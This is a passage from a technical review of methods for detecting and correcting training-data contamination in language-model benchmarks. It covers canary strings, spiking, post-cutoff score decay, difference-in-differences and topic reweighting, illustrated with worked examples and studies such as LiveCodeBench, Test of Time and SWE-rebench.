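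The limit also applies only to papers that a model can describe from the title. If the prompt works for only half the papers a model has read, the limit on true exposure doubles to 52%. Evaluators can estimate that fraction by running the same prompt on equally obscure papers that the model has almost certainly read. If the model cannot describe those either, its failure to describe the new papers is not evidence that it hasn't read them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probe cannot detect paraphrased memories or memories of a method, and so cannot rule out contamination.

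Release dates are better evidence than the probe here. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, before any of the target papers, so it cannot have trained on them. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, so its training data could include several months of them. IdeaScientist's lead over the best rival system was 3.3 points on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 11.5 and 12.9 points on two open models from April 2026. Memory is not an obvious explanation, because the rivals ran on the same models, but 10 titles are too few to examine the contrast properly. The probe also left out the trained version of the system, which learned from 14,500 papers published in the same months as the test papers.

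### Marking and planting test items

Benchmark owners can make exposure easier to detect by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it, and OpenAI urges them to do this strictly. An evaluator can also ask a model to complete the string. The odds of guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits are about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a model that supplies them must have been exposed to the string somewhere, though not necessarily next to the tasks.

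A canary string protects only the files that contain it. The string is lost when someone copies a task into a blog post or turns it into a training exercise, and the papers, repositories and reviews behind research tasks never had one.

Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data, which they call spiking. The developer chooses the items at random, records how many copies of each went in, and keeps other items out. After training, the developer compares the model's confidence on the two groups to learn how to convert confidence into a probability that the model has seen an item. The developer can use that probability to correct the model's score on the rest of the benchmark.

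One correction gives each task a weight of one minus the probability that the model has seen it, so that suspect tasks count for little. A second, the combined estimate, replaces part of each suspect result with a prediction of how the model would have done without exposure. For a task with result *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong), exposure probability *e* and predicted success rate *c*, it uses

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *y*

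and averages over all the tasks. Here is an invented example with five tasks.

| Task | Result *y* | Probability of exposure *e* | Predicted success unaided *c* | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The raw score is 60%. Weighting lowers it to 40%, and the combined estimate lowers it to 32%. The combined estimate is lower because the leaked tasks, A and B, are also the hardest. Weighting nearly removes them, which leaves an easier benchmark, while the combined estimate keeps them and accounts for their difficulty.

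The researchers tested the corrections on the Hubble pairs, where the model without the inserted items provides the uncontaminated score. Converting confidence into a probability of exposure took only about 10 spiked examples, and the conversion often carried over from one benchmark to another. Even spiked Wikipedia passages were often good enough. Predicting how a model would have scored without that exposure took far more data, and this prediction matters most when the leaked tasks are the hard ones.

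Only a model's developer can deliberately add test items to its training data, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's records. Like membership inference, the correction is also weak for text that appeared only once in the training data. The experiments inserted the test items themselves, but a model usually learns the answer to a research task from the source paper or the project's code, where it is worded differently. To calibrate for this, a developer would have to choose at random which papers and repositories to train on, before anyone knows which of them will end up in a benchmark.

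## Interpreting a score difference before and after the cutoff

A model's scores on pre-cutoff and post-cutoff items are not enough to show whether it memorised any of the older items. Evaluators often rely on these scores alone, without checking directly for exposure. They conclude that the model memorised some of the older items if it does worse on the newer ones, and that it memorised none if it does equally well on both.

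### Where the inference came from

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Horace He posted a small test of the model on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Of the site's easiest problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed up by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. Both models had a stated cutoff of September 2021, so the set included problems from before and after it.

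They also added a measure of exposure, by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. If memory helps a model, it should do better on problems with more mentions, but only on those from before the cutoff. They tested this with a regression of the form

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × post-cutoff,

which estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for older and newer problems. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association. For each unit increase in the logarithm of the mentions, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case rose by a factor of 1.045 on older problems (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and 1.000 on newer ones (0.986 to 1.014).

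This pattern is better evidence of memorization than a fall in scores is, because harder problems would also lower scores after September 2021 but would not obviously remove the link between GitHub mentions and success. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose odds ratio went from 1.025 to 1.014, a change small enough to be chance. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems, so the link could not be tested on them.

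There are two reasons to be cautious about the Codeforces result. The regression counts every test case as a separate trial, but the tests of one program tend to pass or fail together, so the true intervals are probably wider than those reported. The effect of difficulty also changed at the cutoff (for GPT-4, its odds ratio went from 0.084 to 0.204), so something besides exposure may have changed too. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden causes.

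*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison a standard part of a benchmark. It collected 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024, labelled each with its contest date, and let users score a model on any period. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores also fell after its stated cutoff in late 2023.

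GPT-4 Turbo's stated cutoff was April 2023, so its training data should not have included any of the problems. Its scores did not drop sharply that autumn, so a sudden rise in difficulty probably does not explain DeepSeek's sharp drop. Claude 3's scores did not drop sharply either, although its August 2023 cutoff meant that its training data could have included the summer's problems. Problems can therefore predate a model's cutoff without giving it a visible advantage. Scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly steady for all models, perhaps because the DeepSeek and GPT-4o training data covered LeetCode better.

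### Three parts of the gap

Post-cutoff decay can combine three things: memory of the older items, background knowledge that the model lacks about newer work, and drift in the items. If *M*, *K* and *D* are the points that each contributes, then

score on older items − score on newer items = *M* + *K* + *D*.

A thought experiment defines each part of the score difference. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025, and the model scores 62% on items from 2025 and 50% on items from 2026. Its developer then retrains it twice, leaving out more of the data each time.

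| Model and items | Score | Fall from the row above | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2025 items | 62% | | |
| Retrained without the items' sources, answers and copies, 2025 items | 58% | 4 points | Memory (*M*) |
| Retrained without any text from 2025, 2025 items | 56% | 2 points | Background knowledge (*K*) |
| Original model, 2026 items | 50% | 6 points | Drift (*D*) |

Background knowledge includes a library's new functions, the names of recent methods and a sense of which results are typical. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a 2021 finding that models predict text less well the further it lies beyond their training period. Background knowledge is not contamination, but it matters to anyone predicting how a model will perform on next year's research, because the model will lack this kind of knowledge about that year.

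Only drift can easily be negative. If the newer items are 6 points easier, a model that gains 4 points on the older items from memory and 2 from background knowledge will show no gap. Drift must therefore be measured separately.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's success at forecasting research topics in periods before and after its stated cutoff. It succeeded 74.4% of the time before the cutoff and 72.8% after, a difference of 1.6 points with a confidence interval from −5.3 to 8.5. That interval covers only chance variation in which episodes entered the test. The two periods also differed in how many papers they contained and perhaps in difficulty, so contamination could add more than 8.5 points. Li and colleagues say that the interval cannot bound the effect of contamination for this reason.

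Some gaps have an obvious explanation. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models forecast the outcomes of real events. Every model with enough data was more accurate on questions whose outcomes came before its cutoff, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. Memory is the most likely cause, because a model that remembers the outcome already has the full answer. Most research tasks need more than one remembered fact, and their gaps are usually smaller and harder to explain.

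Using one split date for models with different training cutoffs can also obscure the score difference. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 data science tasks at June 2024 for all 16 of its models, from the older DeepSeek-Coder-33B to GPT-5.4. Pass rates were 3.5% lower on the 96 newer tasks, but GPT-5.4 had probably trained on material from after June 2024, so some of those tasks may have been in its training data. *DSEffi-Bench* presents the result only as a sensitivity check.

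### When the fall does not appear

In *Test of Time*, a 2026 paper at the ACL conference on language processing, Zhang, Dev and colleagues challenged the inference directly. They gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from the papers into questions, each with a single answer and a solution of more than five steps. After filtering, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the months.

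Eight models answered the questions without web access. The table gives the change in each model's accuracy after its cutoff, in percentage points. A positive number means the model did better on newer papers. The last column covers a separate test on 400 of the papers, in which three of the models filled in words missing from the abstracts.

| Model | Cutoff | Physics questions | Mathematics questions | Missing words |
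|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Oct 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Jul 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Aug 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 | |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |
| o3-mini | Oct 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 | |
| o4-mini | Jun 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |

On the generated questions, the 16 changes averaged +2.19 points. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78 and call the improvement statistically significant. Their calculation treats the 16 changes as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions in each subject. All eight physics results rose, which could have happened because the newer physics questions were easier.

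By a rough calculation, if a cutoff splits the questions in half, one model's change in one subject has a margin of error of about 6 points. Averaging 16 unrelated changes would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points, which matches the published interval. If all the models succeeded and failed on the same questions, the margin would fall only to about 4.4 points. With a more realistic correlation of 0.4 between models, it would be about 3 points, and the interval would run from roughly −1 to +5, so the apparent improvement could be chance. Even the widest of these intervals makes an average drop of much more than 2 points unlikely, so the main observation, that scores on these questions did not clearly drop, still holds.

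The explanation for that observation is less certain. Zhang and colleagues propose that rewriting by a language model disguises the papers so thoroughly that the tested models no longer recognise them. Their evidence is that post-cutoff decay reappears when the questions keep the original wording, as in the test with missing words. But the three falls in the table are small, and with 2,000 blanks split evenly by date, the margin of error is more than 4 points. Three other models showed larger falls, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on papers from an earlier benchmark, RealMath. Scores fell in all six results, but the contrast between rewritten and original wording is weak when the papers and models are the same.

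A model could also do slightly worse at filling in missing words in abstracts published after the cutoff even if it hasn't memorized the older ones. It can fill in many of the blanks in an older abstract it has never read from its knowledge of the field, but newer abstracts contain newer terms that it may not know.

The growth of arXiv could instead explain the rise in scores on generated questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the archive may now contain more trivial papers, which would yield easier questions. Using o4-mini to write the questions could also cause drift. Its training cutoff falls in the middle of the period, so it may have written different questions about papers it had trained on than about papers that were new to it. o4-mini also graded the answers and was one of the eight models tested.

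### Rewriting a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues next rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems, keeping each solution's algorithm but changing the story, names and test values. For example, an array of numbers might become a list of weights. On the rewritten problems, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear fall after the models' cutoffs. This finding comes from comparing monthly curves, so it can't be used to determine how large a remaining fall could be.

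They also rewrote multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia but kept the answer options. With the rewritten questions, the score change after each model's cutoff went from −1.0 to +2.8 points for GPT-4, from −2.7 to −0.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from −7.6 to −5.0 for GPT-4o-mini. About two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's fall, the largest of the three, therefore remained after rewriting.

If models mostly memorize wording, rewriting the items should remove most of the advantage. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested this in *CleanScore* by deliberately training four models on items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those items, relative to items left out of training, and by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. About 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%) therefore remained after rewording. On that evidence, rewriting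 LiveCodeBench should have reduced the fall by about a quarter rather than eliminated it.

Differences between the experiments could explain this. Opoku and Banahene leaked the items during further training, which probably leaves a stronger memory than pretraining does, and their rewording kept the numbers and the answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the test values. Rewriting can also change how hard a problem is. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes rephrasings that turn right answers into wrong ones and vice versa. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports that rewording alone lowered the accuracy of uncontaminated models by about 21 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

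The separate scores for older and newer problems would help distinguish these explanations. If rewriting the problems removes an advantage the model got from memory, scores should fall on older problems and stay the same on newer ones. The gap could also close because rewriting made the newer problems easier, even if memory still helped as much as before.

### Tracing answers to training documents

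To look for memory more directly, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data. They chose 40 arXiv papers from that data and made two questions from each, one with missing words and one that a language model had generated. They then ranked training documents by their estimated influence on the model's answer. For a document *z*, the estimate is

influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

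where *f* is the log-probability of the answer, *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the document, and ∇ is the slope of each with respect to the model's weights. *G* describes how the error curves as the weights change, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result approximates how much more likely the answer would become if the document counted slightly more in training.

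Zhang and colleagues ranked a sample of 10,000 documents that included the 40 papers. The right paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 questions with missing words (77.5%) and 7 of the 40 generated questions (17.5%). It ranked in the top three for all 40 questions with missing words and 10 of the generated questions (25%). Chance cannot plausibly account for a difference this large.

The difference shows that generated questions are less closely linked to their source papers. But a question with missing words is almost a copy of the abstract, so its source paper is easy to pick out from thousands of mostly unrelated documents. The ranking does not measure whether the model answered correctly. All 40 papers were in the training data, so the experiment cannot show what happens after a cutoff, although Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that scores on contaminated papers do not always decay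 after the cutoff.

How far the finding applies to research ability depends on the answer key. Remembering an abstract's wording helps little with a derivation of more than five steps, so a weak link to the source is reassuring there. In outcome prediction, a remembered result is just as useful after the question is rewritten.

Zhang and colleagues state that the absence of a drop in scores after the cutoff does not prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), however, found no consistent decline on recent exams and treated this as evidence that contamination was not the main reason for high scores. That inference assumes the recent exams were as hard as the earlier ones.

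### A conclusion that memory would work against

Contamination is less of a threat when it would push a result in the opposite direction from the one observed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could judge whether 1,099 research proposals were methodologically sound. The proposals were extracted from ICLR submissions of 2022 to 2026, without the results, and the answer key came from the reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 73.9% of the proposals that reviewers had rated as unsound.

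Ho and colleagues argue that a model that remembered the reviewers' verdicts from its training data would reject more weak proposals, so memory would make the false approval rate look too low. When they repeated the test using only ICLR 2026 papers and only models with documented cutoffs before September 2025, the rate was 77.5%. Hiding method names and other identifying phrases in the full set changed the average rate by only about one point, to 75.0%.

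These checks support the stated conclusion that the models approve too many weak proposals. Models that should not have seen the papers also do this, so the result does not depend on memory. Ho and colleagues sensibly claim only a reduced risk of contamination for the 2026 test, since resubmitted papers may have been public earlier.

The 3.6-point difference does not measure how much memory helped on older papers. The false approval rate varied between 67.2% and 79.6% across the five years without a steady trend, so a difference of this size is not unusual. The 73.9% also appears to be the average of all 12 models, since the paper reports the same figure as its overall average elsewhere, while the 77.5% comes from only some of them. Changes in reviewers' standards may also have contributed to the difference.

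The argument about the direction of the bias is also limited, because memory could raise the false approval rate. A model might remember a paper's confident claims or its later success at another conference and approve the proposal because of them. Hiding the names makes this less likely as a general explanation, but memory could still make the model more likely to approve some proposals and less likely to approve others, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

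### A gap that its authors decline to interpret

In *SGAnalog*, Li and Ding (2026) compare scores before and after the cutoff but don't treat the difference as a measure of contamination. Their benchmark uses open-source electronic circuits, and one task asks a model to turn a circuit diagram into a text description of the connections. Each of the 66 diagrams has the date of the exact version that its designers submitted for manufacture, so the researchers could split the diagrams at each model's stated cutoff.

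| Model | Stated cutoff | Correct before cutoff | Correct after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | 62.3% of 53 | 30.8% of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 2026 | 45.3% of 53 | 30.8% of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | 22.6% of 53 | 7.7% of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Jan 2025 | 40.0% of 30 | 38.9% of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | 10.7% of 28 | 15.8% of 38 |

Li and Ding give three reasons not to treat Claude Fable 5's fall of more than 30 points as strong evidence of memorization. The circuits on the two sides of the cutoff differ in difficulty, copies of one design can appear on both sides, and an earlier version of a design may have been public before the dated one. The sample of newer tasks is also very small. Fable 5 solved 4 of 13, and the margin of error on its fall is about 28 points. The three models with cutoffs in early 2026 all did worse on the same 13 tasks, which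 would happen if those tasks were harder.

### Difference-in-differences

A second model can help to remove drift from the gap. The evaluator needs one model that could have trained on the older items but not the newer ones, and a comparison model with an earlier cutoff that could not have trained on either. Economists use the same method, difference-in-differences, to study the effects of policies. If *E* is the exposed model's score and *C* is the comparison model's, the estimate is

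(*E* on older items − *E* on newer items) − (*C* on older items − *C* on newer items).

Suppose the exposed model is the one from the imaginary experiment above, which scores 62% on 2025 items and 50% on 2026 items. The comparison model, whose training data ends in 2024, scores 50% on the 2025 items and 44% on the 2026 items.

| Model | 2025 items | 2026 items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to 2025 items | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
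| Exposed to neither | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Difference | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |

The comparison model cannot have memorized any of the items, so its 6-point drop is an estimate of drift. Subtracting this from the exposed model's 12-point drop leaves 6 points as the estimated effect of exposure.

The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that both models' scores would have fallen by the same amount if neither model had seen the 2025 items. It also requires that the stated cutoffs are right and that both models answer the same items under the same conditions. If the comparison model had seen some of the 2025 items, the drop in its score would be too small, and so would the estimate.

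The assumption that both models' scores would fall equally without exposure is hard to justify when one model is much stronger. Suppose a weak comparison model falls from 30% to 20% and a strong exposed model falls from 95% to 90%. The estimate is 5 − 10 = −5 points, which would mean that exposure lowered the strong model's score on the older items. But a model at 95% has little room to show a change. Measured in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the strong model's fall is larger, at 0.75 against 0.54, and the estimated effect of exposure becomes positive. In the main example, both scales give about 6 points because all four scores are close to 50%. An evaluator can guard against this problem by choosing models with similar scores on the newer items.

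Few benchmarks have both exposed and unexposed models of similar ability. Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate contamination by grouping models by whether they were newer than a benchmark. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to be unexposed. A larger set of 69 models included only a few unexposed ones, all old and weak. On GSM8K, the estimated effect was positive with one way of averaging the items and negative with another. The estimate became stable only when they chose a benchmark from the middle of the period, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

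The best comparison for an exposed model would be an earlier version with the same design and size but less recent training data. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate version for each year's end from 1999 to 2024. They asked the models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in a given quarter, then compared consecutive versions on quarters whose growth figures were published between the two cutoffs. The newer version did better in only two of five comparisons, but each comparison had just 16 to 20 items, and the intervals were too wide to show whether the models had memorized anything.

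The same study, by Arunkumar and colleagues, shows why a comparison model is a better baseline than an assumed score for guessing. A version of ChronoGPT trained on data up to 2011 reached an AUROC of 60% on growth figures from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known. General expectations about dates and eras were enough to beat the 50% expected from guessing.

The number of items also seriously limits research benchmarks. Because both models answer the same items, some of the random variation from item selection cancels out. But with scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.4 between the models' results, an evaluator would still need about 1,300 items in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. With 500 in each, the margin of error would be almost 7 points.

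The existing SGAnalog tasks allow a small version of the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated cutoff is a year earlier than Fable 5's. By these dates, 23 tasks postdate only Gemini's cutoff and 13 postdate both. Comparing the two models on these groups would give an estimate with drift removed, but its margin of error would be tens of points because there are so few tasks.

### What the remaining 6 points contain

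Even when every assumption holds, the 6 points in the main example combine the effects of memory of the items and background knowledge. The exposed model trained on the papers behind the 2025 items, but also on other writing about the field from that year. In the imaginary experiment, memory accounted for 4 of the 6 points and background knowledge for 2. Without the retrained models, an evaluator could not tell whether memory accounted for 4 of the points, all of them or none. If the assumption of equal falls is wrong, the 6 points also include some drift.

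New tasks about old material can separate memory from background knowledge. The evaluator writes tasks on 2025 topics whose answers have never been public. One way is to run new experiments, as Bansal and colleagues did with old Kaggle competitions. Background knowledge from 2025 can help with these tasks, but no model can remember their answers. Suppose the exposed model leads the comparison model by 12 points on the public 2025 items and by 6 points on the 2026 items. If it leads by 8 points on the unpublished 2025 tasks, background knowledge accounts for 2 points of the 12-point lead (8 − 6) and memory for 4 (12 − 8). This works only if the new tasks draw on the same skills and background knowledge as the public ones, and the additional scores have their own margin of error.

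## Measuring changes in topic and difficulty across the split

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison model that was not trained on any of the items, and few research benchmarks have one. Evaluators can also check whether the newer items cover different topics or are harder.

### New subjects and AI-written papers

Research topics can grow quickly. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the number of ICLR submissions on test-time scaling, which improves a model's answers by using more computation to produce them, rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026.

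| Topic | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling | 34 | 323 | +850% |
| Language models as judges | 72 | 230 | +219% |
| Language model agents | 107 | 318 | +197% |
| Graph neural networks | 416 | 444 | +7% |
| Generative adversarial networks | 76 | 78 | +3% |
| Transfer learning | 92 | 76 | −17% |

ICLR received 8 papers on test-time scaling for every 100 on graph neural networks in 2025, and 73 for every 100 in 2026. Random samples of papers from the two years would therefore test knowledge of different subjects. The top three topics in the table come from a list of the fastest growers, so most topics changed less. Some of the growth may also be renaming, because Xu and colleagues matched papers to topics by their wording and would have missed papers that used an older name for the same idea.

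The number of papers is also growing, with arXiv receiving a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. From October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. A benchmark with items from before and after the limit therefore draws on papers submitted under different rules. Thin papers may also yield easier questions, which is one possible reason for the rise in scores in *Test of Time*.

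More of the text in papers now comes from AI. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) ran a commercial detector on computer science papers from arXiv. The share it flagged, excluding literature reviews, rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists a similar rise, from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, for full papers from Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS. The increase is more certain than the exact share. For computer science preprints up to January 2024, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists one estimate of up to 17.5% and another of up to 35%.

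AI-written sources could change scores even if the model never saw them in training. Language models can probably predict each other's prose more easily than human prose, so filling in missing words may be easier in newer abstracts if more of them are AI-written. This would hide some of the benefit of having memorised older abstracts. Evaluators can report separate scores for papers that a detector flags as AI-written and those it doesn't, but the detector's error rate may change as models and writing habits change.

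### What dated code benchmarks show

Software changes as developers retire old functions and repair security flaws, so the right answer to a coding task can depend on the library version. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in AI-written code, therefore recommends reporting scores on matched tasks that are uncontaminated or postdate the cutoff. Matching is difficult, as two regularly updated bug-fixing benchmarks show.

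*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from issues created between January 2024 and April 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. The researchers say this gap raises concerns about overfitting to SWE-bench, but the two benchmarks also draw on different projects.

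The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 newer tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of the other 1,103, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score on those 216 tasks was still 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified, so the choice of repositories seems to explain only about 4 points of the 24-point gap. Memorization could explain some of the rest, but so could harder bugs or vaguer instructions, since an automated process selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live without the manual checks used for SWE-bench Verified.

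The mix of projects also changes with each update. According to SWE-bench-Live (2025), the benchmark had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories in June 2025, up from 93 repositories a month earlier. Comparing the original tasks with the added ones would therefore partly mean comparing different projects.

The agent's success rate stayed fairly steady across the five quarters in which users reported the bugs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer issues are not inherently harder. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ran into autumn 2024, so it may have included fixes for many of the earlier tasks. A steady rate could mean that neither memorized fixes nor changes in the tasks had any effect, or that the newer tasks were easier and this offset the lack of memorized fixes.

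*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence about drift. It tested models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025. Four of the models were released before January, so they could not have trained on the fixes in either batch.

| Model | January tasks solved | March–April tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
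| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

If anything, the later tasks were slightly easier. GPT-4.1 nevertheless fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, but its stated cutoff, June 2024, is earlier than both batches, so the fall is not evidence of post-cutoff decay. Chance could easily explain all of these changes. The published percentages imply that the batches held 117 and 105 tasks, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points on GPT-4.1's fall. The standard errors in the paper are only about 1 point because they cover only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

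Changes to the test itself can look like drift. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking solved 43.8% of the January 2026 tasks and 57.4% of February's. The model came out in November 2025, so memorisation cannot explain the rise. Between the two batches, the organisers removed a limit of 80 steps per task and began naming functions that the hidden tests call. To separate the effect of these changes from drift, they would have to rerun the January tasks under the new rules.

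The batches were also small. January's had 48 tasks, according to the news site AI-Radar, and February's had 57. The margin of error on a change in one model's score between batches of this size is more than 15 points. The organisers have since moved to larger batches, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports 110 tasks for an update covering March to May.

Some newer benchmarks are harder by design. Solutions in DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks written by people, need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. A lower score on DeepSWE would therefore not show that ordinary bugs have become harder to fix.

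### Comparing and reweighting topics

To measure a change in topics, an evaluator gives every item a label from a fixed list, without looking at its date, and compares each topic's share before and after the cutoff. Suppose a model solves 70% of items on topic A and 40% on topic B, whatever their age. If topic A makes up 60% of the older items and 30% of the newer ones, the scores are

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% on the older items, and

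0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49% on the newer items.

The score falls by 9 points although the model's ability on each topic has not changed. To remove the effect of the mix, the evaluator combines the newer scores using the older shares:

adjusted score = Σ *wₖsₖ*,

where *wₖ* is topic *k*'s share of the older items and *sₖ* is the model's score on newer items about topic *k*. Here the adjusted score is 58%, so the mix accounts for the whole fall.

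Now suppose the model solves only 65% of the newer items on topic A and 35% of those on topic B. The raw score is 44%, and the adjusted score is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 35% = 53%. The change in topic mix accounts for 9 points of the 14-point gap, and the other 5 come from something else, such as memory, missing background knowledge or harder items within each topic.

The same adjustment can be made item by item. Each newer item on topic A counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times, and each one on topic B counts 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 times. This makes the score less precise. If *v* is an item's weight, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision is about

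(Σ*v*)²/Σ*v*².

For 100 newer items in this example, that is 10,000/143, or about 70.

A list of topics can miss differences that nobody thought to label. To find them, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell older items from newer ones and test it on held-out items. An AUROC near 50% means the classifier found no difference. A higher value is a reason to check which features it used. On arXiv papers, Das and colleagues' classifier reached 75% without consulting a language model. Many features reveal an item's age without making it harder, so evaluators should remove dates, version numbers and the years of cited works before training.

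The classifier can also supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of older and newer items and gives a newer item a probability *p* of being old, that item's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). An item with *p* = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with *p* = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. If the classifier separates the groups almost perfectly, nearly all newer items have weights close to zero, so the few that look old determine the score.

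Reweighting fails when a topic appears on only one side of the split. Suppose 20% of the newer items concern a subject that did not exist before the cutoff. Its older share is zero, so those items get no weight, and the adjusted score covers only the other 80%. The evaluator should report the new subject's score separately and not treat it as evidence about memory. If a topic has older items but no newer ones, the formula cannot be applied at all, because there is no newer score to multiply by the topic's older share.

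Broad labels can also hide change within a topic. A 2023 paper on language model agents may describe a much simpler system than one from 2026. Narrower labels reduce this problem but leave fewer items under each label, and eventually too few to compare.

### Measuring difficulty

Human effort is the most direct measure of how hard a task is. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long a programmer would need to fix each bug. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) groups these estimates into less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and an hour or more. Comparing older and newer tasks within one group keeps a change in the mix of easy and hard bugs from affecting the result.

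Wu and colleagues used these groups to measure the effect of removing SWE-bench Verified tasks flagged as contaminated. For bugs that take 15 minutes to an hour, removing the flagged tasks lowered scores by 55.8% for models from 2023 but by almost nothing for models from 2025. They take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The drop may have shrunk partly because newer models solve more of the tasks, since a model that solves nearly every task in a group will score about the same whichever ones are removed.

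These times are estimates. Measured times and solve rates would be better, but experts are expensive. They also now often work with AI, so a bug that takes 20 minutes in 2026 might have taken an hour in 2023 without being any harder. A fair comparison needs the same people to attempt older and newer tasks in random order, with the same tools.

The size of the reference fix is much easier to measure. In SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of the bugs whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved under 10% when the fix touched at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none when it touched seven or more files. If the share of very small fixes fell from 50% to 30%, and the agent solved 10% of all other bugs, its score would drop from 29% to about 21%. Evaluators should compare the whole distribution of sizes, because a few huge changes can raise the mean well above the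 typical size. The fixes in SWE-bench-Live have a mean length of 103 lines but a median of 24.

The size of a fix is a poor guide to the difficulty of a single task. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that a change to many files may be one simple edit repeated, while a fix in one file may be hard to find because the bug report is unclear. A programmer using AI might also write a longer fix for the same bug than one who isn't.

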